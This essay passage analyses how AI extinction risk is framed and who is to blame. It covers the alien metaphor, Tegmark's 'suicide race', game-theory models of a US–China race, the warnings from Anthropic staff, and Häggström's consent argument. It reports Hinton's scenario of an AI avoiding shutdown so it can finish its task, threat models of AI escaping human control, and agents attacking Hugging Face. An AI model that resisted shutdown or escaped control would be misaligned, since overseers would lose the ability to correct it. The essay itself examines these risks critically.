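If a model does something terrible that nobody at the company asked for, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it grew the model and never designed the behaviour. That would rebut the charge that its engineers intended the harm, but not the charge of negligence. A gardener doesn't design giant hogweed, whose sap burns the skin, but can still be blamed for planting it beside a school.

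Strangeness can even increase a keeper's liability. Under English law, someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. The owner of an ordinary dog is usually liable only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. In court, the answer to Barnett's question about the chimpanzee and the golden retriever would therefore affect only how easily the owner could escape liability, and the judge would not blame the animal in either case.

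Yudkowsky and Soares use "grown" as an accusation. They argue, roughly, that the builders don't understand what they are making, know that they don't, and should stop because it may kill people who never agreed to the risk. The builders can't use their ignorance as an excuse, because they had reason to suspect a danger and have told newspapers about it.

Hinton describes a case in which responsibility is harder to divide. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that AIs' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that even without a bad actor they may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. For example, an AI with a harmless task might work out that it can't finish if someone switches it off. The user chose the task, the company trained the system, and the machine came up with the subgoal, so the user and the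 company could each blame the other or the machine.

Harari's comparison of AI to a knife raises the same difficulty. He told his audience in Davos that a knife is a tool, because its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself. This takes some of the blame away from the person using the AI, but it ought to draw attention to the company that supplied it. He also asked leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons. If they did, a company might try to avoid liability by arguing that the AI should pay for the damage it had done, even if the AI had no money.

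### Aliens with authors

In the autumn of 2026, several speakers still described AI as an alien mind but again acknowledged that people make it. Hinton, for example, said that "we're creating alien beings". He used the phrase again in November in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), where he called the chance that AI would exterminate humanity "significant". He said people could still do a lot to prevent this but were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

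Sharing the planet, like adapting, is advice for after the aliens have landed, but Hinton also wants to slow AI down. The two are consistent if slowing down gives people time to learn how to coexist with AI, which seems to be what he means.

Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic over the speed of its work, told ABC News that summoning an alien species is an apt comparison for creating superintelligence. According to Life.ru's Russian report of the interview, he added that an alien mind we don't fully understand is frightening to think about, even without a particular scenario. In Punjabi Jagran's Punjabi version, people are "inviting" the aliens. With either verb, the aliens come because people call them. The comparison combines Elon Musk's image of a man summoning a demon with Stephen Hawking's image of an approaching alien fleet. It corrects a fault in each, because people can decide not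 to summon the aliens, which need not be wicked to be dangerous.

Coxon says less about why the aliens would harm us. A mind we don't understand is a reason for fear only if it is also powerful and might want something incompatible with our survival. His listeners can accept that a superintelligence would be powerful, since that is what the word means, but they need an argument about its aims.

Other writers used similar wording. *Wir bauen «Aliens»* ("We are building 'aliens'"; Trösch, 2026), a Swiss article, reports researchers' fears of losing control over increasingly opaque systems that improve themselves. *The alien invasion of our own making* (Krattenmaker, 2026), a column in a magazine for nonreligious Americans, goes furthest in assigning responsibility. According to its subtitle, "we created the aliens ourselves" and are now letting them take over "without a fight".

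That sentence makes two accusations against different groups of people. Only the companies, their investors and their staff created the aliens. Far more people are letting the aliens take over, including officials who could regulate the companies, customers who could stop paying them, and perhaps voters who had no part in creating the aliens. "Without a fight" doesn't specify the opponent. If the aliens came from space, people could only fight the aliens themselves, but if people are making them, others could fight the makers in a parliament or a court before the aliens are strong enough to take part.

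## The "suicide race" and the argument about China, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Max Tegmark used the alien framing and the suicide framing in consecutive sentences. The Future of Life Institute, which he heads, had just published its open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the loudest objection he heard was "But China!" Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, replied that six months would hardly change who won. He thought losing control to Chinese minds was no scarier than losing it to "alien digital minds that don't care about humans", and he called the contest "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

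The argument he was answering goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will have decisive power over everyone else.
2. If the United States stops, China will build it.
3. A world under Chinese domination would be much worse than one under American domination.
4. So the United States must get there first.

Someone could dispute the second step by looking for signs that China would stop too, or the third by listing America's own faults. Tegmark disputed the first step. He argued that if the builders lose control of what they build, the power goes to the machine, and their nationality hardly matters. His reply therefore works as well on people who distrust the Chinese government as on people who don't.

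By the autumn of 2024 Tegmark had dropped the "probably". In an October essay on what he called the "hopium wars", he argued against trying to beat China, a strategy that was gaining support in Washington and among AI companies. He defined a suicide race as one in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thought AI was a suicide race because companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

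The next month, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Tegmark how America should respond to China. Tegmark answered that whoever gets AGI first will lose control "to this future machine species and ruin it for everyone" (Web Summit, *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*). He told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that losing control of AGI would be like walking off a cliff. Days later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race" and accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable.

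Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, which is a good reason not to build one today. But loss of control isn't certain, because whoever builds one might find a way to control it first. Much of the argument about China depends on how likely that is.

Tegmark also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about whether anyone can stop alone. In 2023 he wrote that "no player can pause alone". In Lisbon he predicted that the American and Chinese governments would each restrain their own companies, because both want to stay in power, and would only then press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium. The two statements are compatible if by "player" he meant a company, because a government could restrain a company and its domestic competitors at once, though governments also have rivals.

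### Two countries, two choices

A simple game shows how strong a claim the phrase can support. Two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence or refrain. If one wins and the system stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If both refrain, each gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to finish first. But if either races, humans lose control with probability *p*, in which case each country gets −10.

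A country that races against one that refrains gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 11*p*. If it refrains while the other races, it averages −1 − 9*p*. When both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each averages −10*p*.

| Chance of losing control | Neither races | Racing alone | Refraining alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
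| 5% | 0 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | −4.5 | −5.5 | −5 |

A country gains by racing against a rival who refrains only if 1 − 11*p* is above zero, meaning *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Above it, neither country would want to break a mutual halt, even if nobody would punish it for doing so. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave.

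If a rival is already racing, though, a country has reason to race at any risk short of certainty. At a 50 percent risk, it loses 5 by joining in and 5.5 by staying out. Bertrand Russell compared the cold war to a game of chicken, in which a driver who swerves survives. A country that drops out of this race gives up its chance of winning and can still die in a catastrophe the other country causes.

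*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026 by someone who teaches philosophy, works through almost the same game. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thought that, on the safety campaigners' own view, building AGI amounts to using it. Ash also argued that a country can't retaliate if a rival builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it, and concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

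The post shows that the figure depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. The threshold reaches 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good, but one reader pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever. Such a leader could rationally accept a risk that would horrify most citizens.

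Even in a stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. With the payoffs above, that probability must be higher than (1 − *p*)/(10*p*). If the risk of losing control is 10 percent, the country needs to be more than 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back. The threshold falls to 40 percent when the risk is 20 percent, and to 10 percent when the risk is 50 percent. A government that sees a greater risk therefore needs less trust in the other side to stop.

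Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found the same two kinds of game in a different model. One of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either hurries, both lose *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, and a careful country has a 30 percent chance of beating a hasty one. A country that hurries while its rival is careful then gains 1.6 on average, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is less than 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more, mutual caution is stable.

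Abraham and colleagues stress that this helps only if each country can check what the other is doing. They also studied a version in which the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. In that version, caution is easier to keep up when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that careful development also earns more in the meantime. If they are right, the best time to negotiate is well before anyone is close to AGI. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

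### When stopping alone makes sense

In the game so far, two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption and list it among their model's limitations. If a second racer makes both sides hurry, the risk might rise from *p* to a higher figure, *q*. A country facing a racer would then lose 10*q* by joining in and 1 + 9*p* by staying out, so staying out is better when *q* − *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/10. That means the second racer has to add more than five percentage points of risk if the risk from a single racer is 50 percent, and more than eight if it is 20 percent.

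A rise of five points doesn't seem like much for two superpowers skipping safety tests, but nobody has measured it. The answer also depends on what happens after one side finishes. The game assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so the slower country's system can't cause a disaster. In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its writer considered whether the loser's system could cause one too. If each system had an independent 20 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 36 percent. A country would then do better to stop even if it was sure its rival would carry on.

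Under Tegmark's own, more extreme definition, both sides always lose when either finishes, so *p* is 100 percent and staying out is never worse than racing. That fits his prediction that each government would restrain its companies for its own sake. But his conclusion doesn't follow for people who use his phrase and put the risk at 20 or 50 percent. For them, "suicide race" is a strong argument for a treaty, which both sides would want to keep at any risk above about 9 percent. It is a weaker argument for stopping alone, because they would also have to show that a second racer adds to the danger or that the rival might follow their example.

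In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts questions the word "race". She admits that this is hard to get across, because the companies obviously are racing and say so, but she argues that going fast may not be in even their selfish interest. People can compete hard for something they would regret winning, as the Trojans would have competed for the horse if other cities had wanted it too.

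### Tan's suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher, reached a gloomier conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looked at two countries that are both ready to deploy AGI and asked how valuable it must be before one of them does. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it stays under control. If it doesn't, each country loses *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are:

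- for the country that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other country, −(1 − π)*D*

The payoffs for leading and following include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*. This loss cancels out when a country compares the two, so its size doesn't affect the choice, and leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

But a country can expect to gain from deploying AGI only if the first payoff is positive, which requires *V* to be above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, where a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by it. Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and the chance of keeping control is one half. A country will deploy AGI once it is worth 2, but can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 12. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the break-even value would rise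 to 22 but the country would still deploy at 2, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

The small race game contains the same effect. If its rival is certain to race, a country does better by racing than by staying out, by 1 − *p*, and the 10 that each country would lose in a catastrophe doesn't affect that difference. The loss matters when the rival might refrain, because refraining can then prevent the catastrophe. Tan's countries can't prevent it by refraining, since he assumes that if one waits the other will deploy, with the same chance of disaster. He acknowledges this when he compares his work with the RAND game, saying that the RAND game begins before the race, while his begins with the race under way.

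So Tan has shown that fear won't stop a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy. His result leaves open whether fear could stop two countries from getting to that point, and neither the United States nor China has yet built a superintelligence. He dismisses voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs, but this also assumes that each country is sure its rival is about to deploy. In a stag hunt, a pause can last without changing the payoffs if each side believes the other will keep to it. Tan also says his result is consistent with the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 despite experts' warnings, but they would have done the same if their leaders hadn't believed the experts.

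In Tan's model, a country may also deploy AGI first just to keep its rival from doing so. With the numbers above, a country that gave its own AGI a 60 percent chance of staying under control, and its rival's only 50 percent, would do this even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Both countries can have this motive at once if each believes its own AGI is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

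Tan applies the cancellation effect to "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that many people hope would frighten governments into cooperating. He argues that a warning shot would make leaders think a catastrophe would be worse, which would change nothing, or would even speed up a country that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. But leaders might also learn from a disaster that they are less likely to keep control than they thought. In Tan's own formula, cutting the probability of keeping control from 50 to 25 percent raises the value at which a country deploys from 2 to 4. That is a small deterrent when the break-even value has risen to 34.

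Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. In one, a country could post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to be for skipping the certificate rather than for causing a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect after a catastrophe. To make the country as careful as someone who cared about both sides, the sum would have to be twice *D*, which Tan admits no country could pay if *D* is the end of the world. Smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

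The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of AGI's value. Tan suggests doing this by treaty. But a winner with decisive power over everyone seems unlikely to hand over nearly half the prize unless it had already made itself unable to refuse.

### The case for winning

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out the strategy that Tegmark attacked. Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain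 than fighting. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case with more urgency in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He opened it with a passage from Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", written two decades before the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner also wanted to avoid self-destruction, but he thought the free world's survival depended on leading in AI, because dictators could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people completely.

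This last fear deserves more weight than the phrase "suicide race" gives it. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, and some have fallen when their soldiers refused. An army of obedient machines wouldn't refuse, and a dictator whose machines could also watch everybody might never fall. Someone can accept that AI might escape human control and still think it more likely that the wrong people will keep control of it permanently.

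In the race game, such a person would count losing to China as a loss far greater than 1. Suppose the loss is 10, the same as for losing control. The threshold of about 9 percent doesn't move, because it applies to a country deciding whether to race while its rival refrains, and that country can't lose to its rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes this point against Ash. But with a 20 percent risk of losing control, a country would have to be about 79 percent confident that its rival would refrain before holding back itself, up from 40 percent. If the rival is certain to race, stopping alone is never better than racing, however much danger a second racer adds, because the country that stops loses 10 whatever happens. People who fear tyranny this much therefore have good reason to reject a halt by one side. They also have reason to want a treaty, but only one with very good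 inspections.

Aschenbrenner doubted that any inspections would be good enough. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently, so each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and expect the other to do the same. He added that countries had achieved little through climate treaties, which looked far easier.

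His alternative was a comfortable lead for the democracies, which they could use to work on safety. *Situational Awareness* describes the greatest danger as a tight race in which each side abandons caution for fear of the other. He and Tegmark agree on this, and it is a reason to think that a second racer adds a good deal to the risk. They disagree about whether a country can get far enough ahead to avoid that danger. If a lead let the United States cut the risk of losing control from 20 percent to 5 percent, racing a country that had fallen behind would be worth 0.45 to it, more than the 0 it gets from a treaty.

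China, however, would get −1.45, and it wouldn't accept that if it could catch up, steal the technology or destroy the data centres. Katzke and Futerman therefore object that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that states will act rationally to survive, but if so, a state that is about to lose has every reason to start a war before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make loss of control more likely and undermine the liberal democracy that the entente is supposed to protect, because a government with decisive power over its enemies would also have it over its own voters.

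Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacked the moral view behind the entente, calling Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It pointed out that the president of the leading democracy had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. It also disliked the name, which recalls one of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. This criticism weakens the third step of the argument about China, because an American victory is worth less if nobody knows who will govern America, but it doesn't show that China would use superintelligence better.

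In January 2026 Amodei came closer to the language of his critics in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalled a scene from the film *Contact* in which a scientist says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The aliens in this scene are an older species that has been through the same thing, rather than invaders or machines. Amodei called humanity's own passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and a reader who accepts "inevitable" will give treaties little thought. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader asked how anybody knew that America's adversaries would refuse a slowdown if a coalition seriously bargained for it. The same reader suggested that training powerful AI takes so many resources that inspectors could see it and governments could disrupt it. Aschenbrenner's case against treaties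 holds only if both suggestions are wrong, or at least if a country could cheat too quickly for detection to help.

### Blame inside a trap

"Suicide race" is a mild accusation because it describes two governments that would each prefer to stop but are afraid to. Neither looks wicked, just as none of the parties did in the engineers' report on the Edenville dam.

How good an excuse this is depends on which game the governments are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that stops racing alone is exploited, so it seems harsh to blame a leader for not stopping. The duty is to change the payoffs, for instance with Tan's deposits. In a stag hunt, both countries could stop and neither would want to start again. They fail to stop only because each expects the other to race. A government that refuses inspectors or never proposes talks can't then plead that it had no choice, because it is to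 blame for not finding out whether it had one.

In a stag hunt, what people say about the race also affects it. Every time an influential American calls a treaty fanciful, Chinese officials have a little more reason to expect America to race, and therefore to race themselves. Conversely, if Tegmark convinced both governments that the race was suicidal, each would also have grounds to expect the other to stop. His phrase could help make a treaty possible even if his estimate of the risk is too high, though a government that later found this out might feel tricked.

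The phrase also gives Chinese and American leaders a reason to warn each other, since in a suicide race both are about to die from the same cause, whereas the entente treats China as the danger and the democracies as the defence. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* calls for minimum safeguards against the maximum dangers. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, reported that in spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders put Tegmark on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to discuss risks that no country can manage alone.

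Treating rivals as fellow victims makes talks easier, but it can excuse particular people from blame. The players in these games are countries, and Abraham and colleagues say they leave out what individual firms do and assume that governments guide them. Yet companies train the models in both countries, and an American company that lobbies against regulation is not a victim of China. Tan's remedies do identify a culprit, because they penalize whoever deploys without a certificate. His paper has "suicide" in its title, but that penalty would suit the recklessness framing just as well.

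Tegmark himself judges people much more harshly than his phrase suggests. In 2023 he wrote that the heads of AGI companies had the best intentions but that competition made it hard to act on them. By November 2024 he was accusing people who promote AGI of dangling its benefits "disingenuously" when their real motive was power. In a later post he divided people who work on AI safety into two camps, and wrote that those in one camp say superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it.

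The game's payoff table also leaves out countries that aren't racing, such as Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, although the −10 would apply to them too.

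## The builders' own warnings and the charge of recklessness, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told a technology conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, adds that Altman had just invested in a company working on AI safety, and that he would have committed perhaps $100 billion to the subject had he been President Obama. The line about great companies sounds like a joke, but Altman argued seriously in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, because likelier disasters, such as an engineered virus, would probably leave survivors. He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

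In May 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman in signing the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) noted that the signatories included business leaders who were leading the AI boom. The statement itself doesn't mention any company. Pandemics usually start without anyone choosing to start them, so the comparison with pandemics made the builders look like experts offering to help with a natural hazard.

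Critics answered almost at once. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) warned against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. It argued that if the industry leaders who had signed sincerely believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. None of them did, so either they thought the danger was still some way off, which was a reasonable view in 2023, or they thought it was close and carried on. In September 2026 several of Anthropic's own researchers said publicly that the danger might be close.

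### Three posts and a doom loop

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

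People who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (giving AI the aims its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising AI systems, added that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted all three and stressed that none of them was describing an imminent threat. They feared systems that would soon be able to improve themselves.

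Some support came from outside the company. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of research had published his own concerns for humanity earlier that week.

Two days after Coxon's posts, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought Coxon had gathered every current fear into "one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he expected the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government to limit the harm. In this account,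 fear is the problem, Coxon's writing caused it, and the remedy is to continue as before.

Michael wasn't neutral. He was in charge of speeding up the military's use of AI, and he had helped lead talks with Anthropic that collapsed over the company's demand for extra safeguards. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. He could still be right about extinction, but he described the mood of frightened people and gave no reason to think that Hubinger's number was too high.

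Coxon's charge was narrower than his posts suggested. The next day he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, while the company said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

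But someone can work carefully and still be reckless. A driver may be at fault for setting out over a mountain pass in thick fog, even if he steers perfectly. Hubinger described his employer similarly, as people doing their best at something nobody yet knows how to do safely.

### Newport hears a threat

The computer scientist Cal Newport read the same posts and published an essay whose title accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. In his summary, representatives of an American company had announced that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably couldn't prevent it from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping.

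"Threat" isn't quite the right word, because people who make threats usually want something, and neither Hubinger nor Marks had demanded anything. But if a man at a party announces that he is about to drive home drunk and has a one in ten chance of killing somebody, his friends will take away his keys even though he isn't threatening anyone. Most reporters treated the researchers as witnesses to a danger, while Newport treated them like the man at the party, as people who were creating the danger and should be stopped.

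Newport doesn't believe in the danger they described. He thinks the current fear is about one kind of program, an agent that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and sends back the result. Millions of programmers use agents like this with little trouble. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model stripped of its safeguards, few limits on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. Newport had earlier compared giving such agents hacking tools to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. He argued that the companies could stop making the dangerous agents with almost no effect on revenue. That is doubtful, since many customers value an agent more if it can work alone for days.

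The next day Newport (2026) restated the charge in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, but that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build one will care less about what they damage on the way. His example was the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He called OpenAI's behaviour negligent and compared it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. He expected more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but not extinction. His remedy was to restrain the companies chasing superintelligence while other AI research continued, without handing the lead to China.

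So someone who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale can still use the recklessness framing. Newport rejects the successor, alien, demon and finishing line that the other framings depend on, yet he wants outsiders to restrain two of the companies that Coxon and Yudkowsky also blame. His case against superintelligence is thin, however. He says that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses self-improving AI as a story futurists have told since the 1960s, though a prediction's age is no evidence against it.

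If Newport is right, Hubinger and his colleagues only think they are endangering billions of people. Newport blames them anyway, and calls their apparent willingness to risk a "digital holocaust" his last straw. He has a point, because someone who aims what he believes is a loaded gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger has done something terrible even if the gun is empty.

### The taxi and the drawbridge

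A few companies are choosing to build superintelligence, and about eight billion people would die if the choice went wrong, so it is much closer to endangering others than to suicide. Lawyers distinguish a negligent person, who should have noticed a risk, from a reckless one, who noticed it and went ahead without good enough reason. A builder who had never thought about extinction could only be negligent, but Altman, Amodei and Hubinger have all written that they have thought about it.

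The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives the most detailed version of this objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman didn't know the probability of disaster, had vastly more at stake, and hadn't asked the people he was putting at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences increase Altman's duty to hold back.

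The difference in stakes is less clear than the other two, because the possible benefits of AI are also much greater than saving five minutes. A passenger having a heart attack might gladly accept a 1 percent risk to reach the hospital sooner, but would still want to be asked first. People who expect AI to cure diseases think humanity is in that passenger's position.

Requiring each person's consent, as surgery requires a patient's, would let any one of eight billion people veto the project, and the same rule would stop almost every large undertaking. Häggström admits this and asks only for a democratic decision, made in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He says no such election has taken place. This demand is better than "nobody asked me", because it also protects people who might want AI to go ahead, including those who would die of a disease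 that AI would have cured and who never consented to a halt. Nigerians would have no vote in even a perfect American election, which is why Häggström wants binding international agreements as well as American laws.

The people who decide to build AI are still to blame even if others helped them. One defence of the companies is that investors supply the money, governments allow the work, and customers pay for the results. Investors who have read the warnings and expect a profit surely share the blame, as do officials who could stop the companies and don't. Customers who pay for help with a spreadsheet make a small contribution, like the people who ordered robots in *R.U.R.*, but they haven't agreed to a risk of death and can't agree to one for their neighbours.

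The companies rely more on the claim that others would go ahead without them. Fortune (2026) describes their theory that no rival would act as responsibly, so they should build the technology first. This reasoning has a poor record, because it has increased the number of competitors from one to four. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

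The argument still has some merit. If some driver was certain to jump the bridge with you in the taxi, you would want the best driver available, and you might forgive that driver for taking the wheel if they had first done everything they could to stop the taxi. The companies can partly claim to have done this, because industry leaders have called for regulation and a coordinated slowdown. But Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. People who exaggerate their rivals' determination will easily believe that they have no choice.

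The staff can also point out that they would die with everyone else, but the taxi driver would die in a crash too, and doesn't want one either. Somerville's "omnicide" covers killers who die too, but hardly anyone at these companies intends to kill, so the nearest crime would be manslaughter, not murder. The staff also receive salaries and shares for running the risk. "Suicide" might describe what they are doing to themselves, but not what they are doing to other people.

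### Ten percent at a chemical plant

Every driver puts other people at some risk without asking them, so the consent objection must depend on how large the risk is. Häggström wouldn't mind a new AI model that had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation, since crossing the street is probably more dangerous to the world than that. One chance in a million is already uncomfortable, because with eight billion people at risk it means 8,000 deaths on average.

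The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. He put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after the 35th.

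Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets its limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. A member of the public may face at most a one in 10,000 chance of death each year from an industrial activity that benefits society. For workers the limit is one in 1,000.

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If the annual risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving the decade is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives an *r* of about 1.05 percent, or one in 95 a year.

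| Risk | Chance of death per year | Compared with the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| Aaronson's 2 percent, if spread over ten years | 1 in 495 | 20 times |
| Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times |

Hubinger said more than 10 percent, so 105 is a minimum. His figure is also about ten times the British limit for workers, which is higher than the limit for the public partly because workers chose the job and are paid for it. The danger would therefore be intolerable by British standards even if the workers' limit applied to everyone.

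The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, said that a company must reduce risks above these limits almost regardless of cost. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that price, removing Hubinger's risk for one year would be worth about £1.2 trillion to Britain's 70 million people alone.

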